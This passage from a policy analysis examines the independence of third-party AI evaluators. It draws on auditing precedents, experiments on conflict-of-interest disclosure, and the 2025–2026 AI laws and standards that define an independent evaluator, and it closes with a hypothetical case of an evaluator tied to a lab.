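| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who checks the reviewer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI evaluation today | Usually the developer | Developers and philanthropy | Nobody routinely |
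| Gujarat trial | Researchers, by lot | Central pool | Engineering colleges |
| Korean designation | Regulator | Audited company | Regulator |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Industry fund | Industry fund | A second reviewer, in outline only |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Committee of the fund administrator | Fund with compulsory fees | Oversight body |

The compulsory fund is closer to the Gujarat scheme than to Korean designation because, like that scheme, it would keep the audited party from paying the auditor directly and would check a random sample of the work. The quality of auditors' past work would affect their later assignments, much as accuracy did in the more successful version of Hurley and colleagues' experiment. This would address the old Korean complaint that assigned auditors had no reason to improve.

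The fund has only partial precedents. American public companies must pay fees to the PCAOB, but these fund the supervision of auditors, and the companies' audit committees still appoint the auditors. Drug companies' fees pay for reviews that the US Food and Drug Administration does itself. A closer match is the British Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, although it sometimes lets the firm make the appointment.

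### Capture of the fund

A developer that can no longer choose its evaluator has a reason to win over whoever makes the choice. Kalkar and colleagues propose several safeguards against capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. Developers and IVOs would have no part in running the fund, and a public body would approve its budget. Committee members would serve fixed terms, disclose any conflict of interest and step aside when they had one. The fund administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward an IVO for findings it liked. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto them.

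The experience of audit committees suggests how such safeguards could fail. Committee members choosing AI evaluators would need to understand AI evaluation, so many would probably have worked for a developer or hope to do so. Even without a vote, developers could influence the choice by giving technical advice on the request for proposals. In the 2014 tender, the accounting chief had no vote either, but he let EY help draft the tender documents and shaped what the audit committee saw.

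If the committee decided only which bidders were qualified and then drew one of them at random, a developer would gain little from befriending a member, though it could still try to influence who counted as qualified. Kalkar and colleagues allow rotation or competition among qualified bidders but do not require a lottery. Even an imperfect committee would probably be an improvement, because developers can now choose their own evaluators.

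### Too few evaluators

Choosing an evaluator by lottery requires several qualified and eligible candidates. Suppose four organisations can test a model for biological risks. One has recently advised the developer, another's lead tester used to work for the developer, and a third did last year's evaluation and has to rotate out. Only one organisation is left, so the developer knows in advance who will do the evaluation. A fund might respond by admitting less skilled evaluators, but they would find fewer problems, however independent they were.

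Kalkar and colleagues would designate IVOs only for particular kinds of work, let specialists form consortia, and spend part of the fund on training and new entrants. These measures would take years to increase the number of evaluators. When they wrote, the institutions needed to certify AI evaluators and many of the other bodies in their plan did not yet exist, so they recommend introducing the requirements in stages.

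Checking the evaluators' work may be even harder. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same chimney with the same method days later, and a large gap between the readings suggested a bad audit. A second AI evaluator could likewise repeat a standard test on the same version of a model. But there is no similar measurement for checking a judgment about whether a developer's safeguards against sabotage are adequate. If two evaluators disagreed, an oversight body could not always tell whether one was lenient or the methods were immature. Rewarding accuracy, which seems to have helped in Gujarat, is therefore difficult in the reviews that depend most on judgment.

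A pooled fund also leaves the developer in control of access to its models and staff, so evaluators would still need its goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to supply the necessary information, have an arbitrator settle disputes over it, and let an IVO report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. A developer then could not obtain a pass by withholding documents.

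## Whether disclosing ties makes evaluations more reliable

Taking the choice of reviewer away from the company under review requires new institutions and often a new law. Disclosure is much easier to arrange, because the reviewer keeps the job and only has to tell someone about the tie. American auditors already have to do this under the PCAOB's Rule 3526. Before an audit firm takes on a new client, it must describe in writing to the client's audit committee all relationships with the client, or with the people who oversee the client's financial reporting, that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence", and discuss their possible effects with the committee. An older standard required only a yearly letter, which could come too late for a committee that was choosing between firms.

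The duty continues after the appointment. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Guidance on Communications to Audit Committees Related to Independence* (2019) states that every year the firm must describe the relationships, discuss them with the committee, confirm in writing that it is independent, and keep a record of the discussion. A firm that has broken an independence rule but believes it can stay on must also summarise each violation for the committee, according to *Audit Committees* (2019).

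Rule 3526 does not entitle shareholders or lenders to see the relationships an audit firm reports, and the firm decides which ones are worth reporting. The rule does not mention friendship, and a firm cannot report a friendship it has never asked about. EY's questions to its staff did not specifically cover close friendships in the cases the SEC brought in 2016.

### The argument for disclosure

The case for disclosure is that people who know about a tie can allow for it. If an auditor is a friend of the finance chief, investors can treat her clean opinion with more caution. This makes evaluations more reliable if four premises hold:

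1. Disclosing a tie does not make the reviewer more biased.
2. Readers notice the disclosure.
3. Readers discount the reviewer's conclusions by about the right amount.
4. Readers can act on what they now believe.

Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives a similar list of conditions and argues that they are often not met. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with financial conflicts and small sums of money, and none of the experiments involved AI evaluators.

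### How disclosure affects the person with the tie

In the best-known test of the first premise, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid some participants to guess accurately how much money was in jars of coins. Advisers with a better view of the jars helped them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students took part and the six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers who profited from high guesses inflated their advice, and they inflated it more when the guessers knew about the conflict of interest.

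Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. One is moral licensing, the feeling that an honest or generous act has earned a person some freedom to behave worse. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel that the client has been warned and must now look after himself. The other is strategic exaggeration. An adviser who expects the client to discount any figure by ten per cent may add ten per cent first. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a later article by the same three authors, examined both mechanisms and found that each can make advice more biased.

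Moral licensing is probably a greater danger than exaggeration in auditing. An audit opinion is either clean or not, so an auditor has little room to exaggerate it, but she may be more willing to waive a correction if the audit committee already knows about her friendship. An AI evaluator who gives a numerical score could both exaggerate the score and be more willing to overlook a problem.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, repeated the test with a different task. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 of them were filled. Their clients saw only nine dots and earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the right number. Advisers earned $5 if the client's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. About half of the advisers, chosen at random, knew that their clients would learn about these payments.

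| | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Average advice, dots above the correct number | 29 | 92 |
| Average estimate, dots above the correct number | 14 | 100 |
| Clients' trust in the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The clients trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but their estimates were on average even higher than the advice, and the disclosure left them worse off.

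Experiments on financial ties among volunteers may not show how disclosing a friendship affects company directors. *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2014) tested this more directly, in an experiment on 56 active, experienced directors of American companies. According to Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial*, the directors imagined sitting on the board of a biotech company that expected profits of about $800 million. The chief executive would receive a bonus of 30 per cent of base pay if profits reached $810 million, which the company could achieve only by cutting its $40 million research budget. Each million it cut would raise the risk of losing ground to competitors by up to one percentage point.

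| Friendship with the chief executive | Average cut | Directors who cut $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.53 million | 6% |
| Not disclosed | $5.83 million | 28% |
| Disclosed to the board, management and shareholders | $9.71 million | 62% |

Friendship made directors more generous to the chief executive at the company's expense, and disclosing the friendship increased that generosity. The paper's abstract confirms the direction of both effects. The percentages are shares of each group, although some press coverage presented them as shares of the directors who made the large cut. Groups of 17, 18 and 21 directors would fit all the published figures, including those in Harvard Business Review's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO’s Pals on the Board* (2014), which reports that 46 per cent of all the friends made the large cut. If the groups were those sizes, 13 of the 21 directors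 with a disclosed friendship made the large cut. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, because the share would have been 43 per cent if four of those 13 had decided otherwise. The friendships were also imaginary, and a real one might make a director either more indulgent or more careful about appearances.

Non-profit directors who had never sat on a company board behaved differently. *Director friendships with the CEO* (Norman, Rose and colleagues, 2022) found that they managed earnings less for a friend than for a stranger, and that disclosing the friendship did not make them more willing to do so. Non-profit directors who had also served on company boards behaved like the corporate directors in the earlier experiment. Company boards may teach people to look after the chief executive, or may attract people who already think that way. The comparison cannot separate these explanations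 because directors were not randomly assigned to serve on company boards.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports a series of studies that suggest why the results differ. Disclosure reminded advisers of the norms of their setting. It reduced the bias in their advice where they took the norm to be "clients first" and increased it where they thought people were expected to put themselves first. This fits the two kinds of director well, although Sah did not study directors. Disclosure might remind auditors of their professional duty to be sceptical, but it might also remind them that their firm wants to keep the client, as EY's partner knew when his firm sent him to improve relations with a "troubled account".

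The first premise is therefore sometimes true, but we can't rely on it. How reviewers respond to disclosure seems to depend on their profession, and nobody has shown how AI evaluators would respond.

### When people can avoid the conflict

In the experiments with coins, dots and imaginary friends, the researchers gave people a conflict of interest they could not refuse. In two further experiments, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between being paid $5 if the client's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

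The share of advisers who took the conflicted payment was 63 per cent when they did not have to disclose their choice and 33 per cent when they did. Advice was on average 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of clients with an accurate estimate rose from 14 to 35 per cent. In the other experiment, with university alumni as advisers, disclosure reduced the share who took the conflicted payment from 39 to 16 per cent.

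The benefit came mainly from advisers who turned down the conflicted payment. Fewer advisers had a reason to be biased, so clients did not have to work out how biased their adviser was. Advisers who took the payment and disclosed it did not give significantly worse advice than those who took it in secret. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing is weaker when people have chosen the conflict, since they cannot tell themselves that they had no alternative.

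The alumni experiment also tested voluntary disclosure, which worked almost as well: 24 per cent of advisers took the conflicted payment, and all those who turned it down chose to disclose that they had. But clients in this experiment were notified whenever an adviser declined to disclose. In ordinary life, people often don't notice when information is withheld. Films that studios release without showing them to critics earn more than films with bad reviews, apparently because some cinemagoers do not ask why there are no reviews. If auditors or AI evaluators could choose whether to declare their ties, the disclosure form would at least have to show when they had not answered.

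Sah and Loewenstein cite evidence from outside the laboratory. Washington, DC, requires drug companies to disclose what they spend on marketing, and that spending, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010. Without a comparison group, the decline is only suggestive evidence that disclosure reduced spending.

The results on avoidable conflicts can also apply to social ties. An auditor cannot undo a twenty-year friendship, but she can decline the assignment, and her firm can send someone else. She can also avoid making the tie closer. If the EY partner had expected to report every overnight stay at the finance chief's home to the audit committee, he might well have stayed at a hotel instead.

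People can also avoid disclosure while keeping the conflict. Cain warns that a duty to disclose may lead advisers to arrange their affairs to fall just outside the rule, even when doing so disadvantages them. For instance, a rule that covers former colleagues from the past five years gives a firm a reason to wait until the five years have passed.

Reputation may substitute for disclosure in some markets, and disclosure may even weaken reputation's effect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. Concern for reputation restrained self-serving advice only when the conflict was undisclosed. Perhaps clients who already expect bias hold it less against the adviser. If so, disclosure could undermine the incentive that DeAngelo expected to keep large audit firms honest. However, clients in the experiment could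 check the advice against the coins far sooner than investors can check an audit.

### Whether readers notice and discount enough

The most realistic test of how readers respond to disclosure comes from medical publishing. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, during which the journal sent 1,480 papers to reviewers. Some reviewers of each paper received the authors' declarations of conflicts and others did not, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same paper.

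The second premise largely held. In a follow-up survey, 78 per cent of the reviewers who had received the declarations remembered seeing them. Reviewers were also more likely to agree that the authors had significant conflicts when the authors had declared some. They thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them.

Seeing the declaration hardly changed reviewers' ratings, however. Papers with declared conflicts scored 2.85 out of 5 from reviewers who did not see the declaration and 2.96 from those who did. The difference could easily be chance, and discounting the papers for their conflicts would have lowered the scores, not raised them. In earlier research, the journal's editors had said that a difference of 0.4 would typically be needed to change their decision about a paper. Most reviewers who answered a question about their written comments said that the declaration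 had not affected those comments at all.

This does not quite show that the reviewers discounted too little, since nobody knows how biased the papers were. Only 22 per cent of the papers with conflicts had declared commercial funding, while 27 per cent had declared government funding, which may call for no discount. The ratings for the commercially funded papers were 2.85 and 2.88, but there were too few of these papers to rule out a modest effect. As John and colleagues point out, the journal had not told reviewers how to respond to a conflict. They could have recommended rejection, checked the methods more closely or asked for another expert.

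Readers respond to personal ties when asked directly about independence. Cohen and three co-authors studied how investors viewed ties between a chief executive and the audit committee. A conference version of the study from January 2013, *The Effects of Professional and Social Ties*, had 170 nonprofessional investors, and a later version, a working paper that CPA Practice Advisor described in March 2014, had 263. In the later version, the social tie was that the committee's chair and another member had attended graduate school with the chief executive and had kept up regular social contact for the 15 years since.

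In the 2013 version, investors rated committees with no ties as the most effective, those with professional ties lower and those with social ties lowest. In the 2014 version, investors likewise liked companies without ties best and companies with social ties least. This order makes sense, since Bruynseels and Cardinaels found harm from friendship ties but not from professional acquaintance. But the companies in the experiment were invented, so there was no true level of bias to compare with the investors' reaction.

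In the second experiment by Rose and colleagues, however, MBA students acting as shareholders agreed with the research cuts more often when they knew about the director's friendship with the chief executive. The directors had used disclosure as a licence to cut more, so the shareholders should have become more suspicious, but they became less so. This may be because disclosing a conflict makes people seem honest. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least for a while. Investors may therefore be wary in general of directors who are friends with the chief executive, but approve of a particular decision by one who has disclosed the friendship.

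In *Independence in Appearance and in Fact*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2003) could check readers' beliefs against the truth because a computer produced the audit reports. Their study responded to a 2000 SEC rule requiring companies to publish what they pay their auditor for non-audit services. The SEC had introduced a similar requirement in 1978 but repealed it in 1982 because it was of little use to investors.

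The experiment consisted of 12 small markets, each with six investors who traded shares over 15 market days. In half the markets the reports were accurate on average, and in the other half they overstated the shares' value by an average of 10. Some investors learned nothing about the auditor's other services. The rest learned either that the auditor sold such services, which people commonly regarded as a sign of bias, or that it did not. By the third or fourth day, all investors had seen enough results to work out whether the auditor was biased. An index of their beliefs ran from 0, for someone who was wrong and very confident, to 1, for someone who was right and very confident. After that evidence arrived, its average was:

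| Auditor's reports | No disclosure | Disclosure pointed to the truth | Disclosure was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.90 | Almost 1 | 0.70 |
| Biased | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Misleading disclosures made investors' beliefs significantly less accurate, but correct ones did not significantly improve them. Investors kept their first impression of the auditor even after the results contradicted it.

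Prices in the study by Dopuch and colleagues suggest that investors also discounted reports by the wrong amount after a disclosure. When reports were biased, shares should have traded 10 below the reported value. Without disclosure, they traded 9.9 below, because investors learned from the auditor's record. After a disclosure that correctly warned of bias, they traded only 6.7 below. After a disclosure that wrongly suggested bias, shares traded about 3 below the reported value, even though the report was accurate.

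These figures are rough because there were only two markets for each combination. The design also made disclosures misleading half the time, and they may mislead less often in practice. But real investors rarely get such quick and clear evidence about an auditor's record, so they would have to rely more on the disclosure.

Psychology offers some reasons why people discount too little. People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In an experiment that Cain describes, respondents added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, considered whether Attila the Hun was defeated before or after that year, and then guessed the actual year. Their guesses moved towards the number even though they knew it was irrelevant. An auditor's figure is relevant, so it should be even harder to ignore. People also tend to think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie. If they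 see that the auditor is honest, they may not correct for a bias that she herself is unaware of.

When people overcorrect for a disclosed conflict, they harm honest reviewers. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) describes a "disclosure penalty" in clients' reactions to advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. A strict auditor who discloses playing golf with the client's chair would face this penalty too.

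Some experiments have found that disclosure helps readers. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection is especially strong in auditing, where the likely bias is a generous estimate that any reviewer could defend.

### How much discounting is enough

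Suppose an AI evaluator scores a developer's safeguards out of 100, and the safeguards deserve 70. The lead tester is a friend of the developer's head of safety and unintentionally gives the safeguards 73. Readers don't know about the friendship and believe the score, so their estimate is 3 points too high. If the tester discloses the friendship and then feels free to be more generous, the score may rise to 77. Readers who subtract 3 points to allow for the friendship arrive at 74, which is 4 points too high. Their correction would have been exactly right for the original score, but their estimate is now less accurate than it was without the disclosure.

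Other combinations of bias and discount give different results:

| Situation | Bias | Discount | Readers' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie not disclosed | 3 | 0 | 3 too high |
| Disclosed, and the tester becomes more generous | 7 | 3 | 4 too high |
| The same, but readers discount more | 7 | 6 | 1 too high |
| Disclosed, and the tester becomes more careful | 1 | 3 | 2 too low |
| Disclosed by a tester who was never biased | 0 | 3 | 3 too low |

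In general, write b₀ and d₀ for the bias and the discount without disclosure, and b₁ and d₁ for the bias and the discount with it. Disclosure makes readers' conclusions more accurate if

|b₁ − d₁| < |b₀ − d₀|

The discount therefore has to more than offset any increase in bias, but not by so much that it creates a larger error in the other direction. If bias rises from 3 to 7 and readers made no allowance before, the discount has to be more than 4 and less than 10 for their error to shrink.

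In the dots experiment with unavoidable conflicts, disclosure failed this test badly. Without disclosure, advice was 29 dots too high and estimates were 14 too high, which implies an average discount of about 15. With disclosure, the bias in the advice rose by 63 dots, and instead of discounting the advice, estimators added about 9 dots to it on average. When advisers could refuse the conflict, bias fell with disclosure, so disclosure could help even readers who discounted no more than before.

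Readers also have to apply the same discount to testers whom the same kind of tie may affect differently. Suppose two testers each disclose a friendship, and one inflates scores by 6 points while the other does not inflate them. Readers who deduct 3 points from both will be wrong by 3 each time. Without disclosure, they would have been wrong by 6 and by 0, so the average error is 3 either way. To do better, they would need to know which tester the friendship had influenced, and they cannot learn that from the disclosure.

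### Whether readers can act, and who should be told

Even readers who arrive at the right discount may find it hard to act on it. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found in six experiments that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people also feared that rejecting advice after a disclosure would look like an accusation of dishonesty. This happened with nonfinancial conflicts too, so an audit committee chair who learns that the auditor is a friend of the finance chief may feel awkward about asking for a different auditor.

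How much this matters depends on who receives the disclosure and what follows from it.

Public disclosure relies on all four premises, and the third is particularly doubtful. Shareholders who learn of a friendship can sell their shares or vote against the auditor, but they can't question the auditor or look at her working papers. Even if readers can't judge how much a tie matters, the prospect of publication may deter some ties, and researchers need the data. Bruynseels told CPA Practice Advisor that information on social ties like that in her study cost thousands of dollars, and she urged regulators to consider making companies publish such ties. Publication can also do harm if a reviewer or a company assumes it fully resolves the conflict.

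**Disclosure to a body that can replace the reviewer** is easier for the recipient to act on. An audit committee that learns of a friendship can ask the firm for another partner, have someone without the tie check the most doubtful estimates, or choose a different firm, without having to decide how much the friendship biases the auditor's judgment. John and colleagues similarly suggest that journal editors could bring in an extra reviewer or an expert in research methods for a paper with serious conflicts.

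Rule 3526 follows this model. In the 2014 tender, the audit committee could have kept the accounting chief away from the bids if EY had told it about his long reliance on his EY adviser. But the rule worked only if EY volunteered the information. Even then, a committee that leaves the choice of auditor to management, as in the tender that Fiolleau and colleagues followed, might have read the disclosure and done nothing.

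Disclosure has to come before the evaluation begins. Once an evaluator has published its results, the recipient can no longer prevent bias and can only discount the results, a problem that has already arisen in AI benchmarking. The recipient also needs another qualified evaluator to turn to. If there is only one, the most the recipient can do may be to have a second person check the conclusions.

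Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues for a shift from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them, with outside parties involved. The clearest way to resolve a conflict is recusal, which means withdrawing from the evaluation.

**Disclosure as a trigger for recusal** spares people a decision they might find awkward, which is whether a tester should step aside. A rule might bar anyone from leading an evaluation of a team that includes a close friend or a colleague from the past three years. Once a tester declares such a tie, someone else takes over. Readers do not have to notice the tie or discount the findings because of it, and the tester cannot feel that disclosure licenses her to write a biased report, because she does not write it. Nobody accuses her of dishonesty, since the rule applies to everyone.

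Such a rule also makes the conflict avoidable, which mattered in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments. The EY partner would have had to choose between the friendship and the account. Some people in his position would give up the account, and others would hide the friendship. Automatic recusal gives them a stronger reason to hide it than a duty to disclose does, because they lose the assignment if they answer honestly. The firm therefore needs a penalty for false answers that is worse than losing the work.

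Automatic recusal would exclude the stern auditor too. That drawback is easier to accept for a close friendship with the person under review than for a shared university or a job at the same large company ten years ago. For weaker ties, disclosure to a body that can add a second reviewer seems better. None of these experiments tested recusal or replacement, so the argument for them is indirect. It is mainly that they depend less on the kind of reader judgment that the experiments found unreliable.

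## How AI laws and standards define an independent evaluator

The main written rules on who counts as an independent AI evaluator date from 2025 and 2026. They include a statute that requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, and an accord between companies and the White House. Most of them require independence, but their specific conditions for independence mostly concern money.

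### Which rules bind whom

The strictest law is Illinois's SB 315, which was enacted in July 2026. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of these companies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with that section of the law.

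California passed two laws in September 2026. Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an IVO if it demonstrates "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers don't have to use a designated IVO, so organisations that don't meet this test can still evaluate models but can't use the title. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the same agency by 2029.

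The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (Appendix 3.5).

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, and in 2026 added minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Neither binds a developer that has not agreed to it. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

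Both federal proposals on IVOs were still at an early stage in October 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER AI Act was a bill introduced in July. Under both, licensed IVOs would assess the most capable models twice a year for catastrophic risk. The discussion draft would leave licensing mainly to CAISI, which also tests models. Kalkar and colleagues advise against combining these roles, because a body that licenses evaluators has a conflict of interest if it also competes with them or relies on their methods.

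Other states have tried smaller steps. Connecticut passed a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, and Virginia commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would require a licensed IVO to be independent of the AI industry as a whole and let the state revoke the licence if that independence was compromised.

| Text | Force | Conditions on the evaluator | Selection |
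|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1's recusal rule | Voluntary standard | No direct equity in the developer, held personally or by immediate family | Not a factor in the rule |
| The Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators | Voluntary | No significant commercial ties; no reward that depends on the result; relevant conflicts disclosed and managed; full editorial control | Might count as a conflict to disclose |
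| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Binds signatories | Qualified, independent and external | Signatory makes the arrangements |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Competent and financially independent | Developer retains the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Law, voluntary designation | Expertise, independence, documented methods | State decides who qualifies; developers need not use them |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registration by 2029 | Registration with the state | State keeps a registry |
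| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor | OpenAI chose its own assessors |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill | A federal licence | Commerce Department licenses IVOs |
| Brundage and colleagues | Recommendation | Financial relationships disclosed; cooling-off periods in both directions | Standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors |
| Charnock and colleagues | Recommendation | The Forum's conditions, plus possible rotation, cooling-off periods and disclosure of personal conflicts | Developer and evaluator agree terms in advance |

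Only the last row of the table explicitly mentions personal conflicts. A friendship could also count as a "relevant" conflict under the Forum's condition, or prevent an evaluator from being "independent" under the EU Code and SB 813, but whoever applies these texts has to decide. The phrase "financially independent" in SB 315 would not normally rule out a friendship, although a definition elsewhere in the statute or a later regulation could broaden it.

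### Shares, fees and other services

AEF-1 has the clearest rule on ownership. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people should recuse themselves from evaluating a developer if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. Because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, the rule also excludes many recent employees, but only until they sell. A researcher who leaves a lab with $1 million in shares could sell them and, under this rule, test her old team's model the next day.

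The Forum's 2026 conditions are broader. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, as well as payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome. It is hard to say when a commercial tie becomes significant. A contract worth $300,000 means little to a global consulting firm but could be a third of a small non-profit's income. Even at the consulting firm, the partner who won the contract may depend on it for her bonus.

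The phrase "other rewards" may matter more than the ban on payments. Researchers who probe models risk losing access to them or facing legal threats, according to work cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). If a developer invites back only evaluators who wrote favorably about its last model, the invitation is a reward that depends on the outcome. But no contract would state this condition, and the developer could always give another reason for its choice.

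Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit, as pooled funding is meant to do.

Evaluators can also earn money from a developer by selling it other services. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO should not sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates, an idea they take from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's limits on what auditors may sell. An evaluator that hopes to be hired to fix a developer's safeguards has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Evidence from auditing only weakly supports this rule, since the study of the post-Enron reforms found that banning most non-audit services had no effect on fraud. But the rule has few drawbacks in AI evaluation as long as a developer can buy such advice elsewhere.

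### Past jobs, future jobs and friends

Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a developer it has assessed or one of that developer's competitors. This would reduce the temptation to write a lenient report in the hope of a job. Without it, an evaluator who has worked inside a developer's offices could also take its secrets straight to a rival, so developers may accept this safeguard more readily than other safeguards.

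A waiting period for auditors who want to join a developer doesn't cover people who used to work for the developer and now evaluate it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. It is hard to decide how long these should last, because staff and systems in AI can turn over within two years. By then, a former employee's technical knowledge may be out of date, but she will still have friends from the company.

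Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators disclose relevant financial, professional and personal conflicts, citing the PCAOB's rule on communication with audit committees as a model. They want embedded assessments to run continuously, so the same outsiders might share an office with the developer's staff for years. To reduce the danger of familiarity, they suggest rotating evaluators between reviews or having non-embedded colleagues check the findings from time to time. Periodic checks need fewer people than rotation, but they depend on colleagues being willing to overrule the person who knows the developer best.

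Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and they cite a 2026 analysis by the Center for Democracy & Technology that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. They worry mainly that this produces a shared outlook on which AI risks matter. They list financial, political and ideological conflicts of interest among evaluators, but have no separate category for friendship.

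Friendship and a shared outlook call for different remedies. If a tester is a close friend of the developer's head of safety, another tester can take over. But if nearly everyone in the field thinks alike about AI risk, recusal achieves little, because the replacement probably thinks that way too. Recruiting from other fields is a better remedy for a shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend this, but on the grounds that technical skill alone is not enough to judge how a system works in use.

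### Selection and editorial control

Before these laws, developers' own safety frameworks left outside evaluation largely to the developers' discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as providing for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's where "available and feasible". SB 315 will make an audit mandatory, but the developer will still hire the auditor. The EU Code similarly makes the signatory responsible for arranging outside evaluation.

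Licensing narrows a company's choice of evaluator but does not remove it. If Connecticut approves five IVOs, a company that needs one can still look for the most lenient. Licensing therefore improves on an open market only if the state's test excludes the worst candidates. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

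In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors it had chosen and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible and considers all four assessors credible. If OpenAI's reading is correct, a developer can still satisfy the accord with evaluators it selects itself. The accord also covers a board committee. Companies could have that committee choose the evaluator, much as an audit committee chooses the auditor, with the same risk that the committee leaves the choice to management.

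The Forum's conditions give the evaluator full editorial control over the report, and Charnock and colleagues would add only a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information. The developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluation firms it has not worked with before. Such a right is hard to reconcile with full editorial control, even if Anthropic uses it only to protect trade secrets.

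Editorial control protects an evaluator from interference by the developer, but an evaluator who is friends with the safety team can still write a lenient report.

### One evaluator under two sets of rules

Alder is an invented non-profit with six staff. Its three founders worked on the safety team of a large AI lab until two years ago and have since sold all their shares in it. A foundation pays their salaries, and they charge the lab nothing. The lab's head of safety chooses Alder to assess whether her team's safeguards work. She used to manage two of the founders and is still a close friend of one.

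Alder meets SB 315's conditions as Kalkar and colleagues report them. Its founders are competent, since they know the lab's systems better than almost any outsider. It is financially independent in the ordinary sense, and more clearly so than a firm that bills the lab for its work. Being chosen by the lab does not disqualify Alder, because the statute requires the developer to retain the auditor. Unless a definition or regulation adds further conditions, Alder could perform the yearly audit.

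The Forum's 2026 conditions are harder to satisfy. Alder has no commercial tie to the lab and receives no payment that depends on the result, and the lab could grant it full editorial control. But Alder must also disclose and manage relevant conflicts. The founders' old jobs are plainly relevant, and so is the friendship, although Alder might persuade itself otherwise. To manage the conflict, Alder could keep the friend out of the assessment or have someone without ties to the lab check the conclusions. It could also do no more than add a sentence to an appendix. Alder can therefore probably meet these conditions too, though the effort required depends on how strictly it interprets "manage".

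Alder is independent in form under the first text and perhaps under the second, but it is not independent in substance under either. Its founders share a career with the people under review, one founder is a friend of the person in charge, and Alder got the assignment through her. AEF-1's recusal rule would not apply to anyone at Alder, since nobody there owns shares in the lab. The rule would, however, exclude someone with no other connection to the lab if her husband held a few of its shares.

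A three-year cooling-off period for former staff would bar the founders from evaluating the lab for one more year, but the friendship would remain afterward. If the lab's board chose the evaluator without deferring to the head of safety, Alder would no longer depend on her for the appointment.

### Why drafters may prefer narrow tests

Drafters have good reason not to exclude people like Alder's founders, because few people have the relevant expertise. Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket ban on anyone with earlier connections to a frontier developer impractical and undesirable for this reason. There is also no certification for AI evaluators yet, so a state cannot easily identify capable outsiders from other fields.

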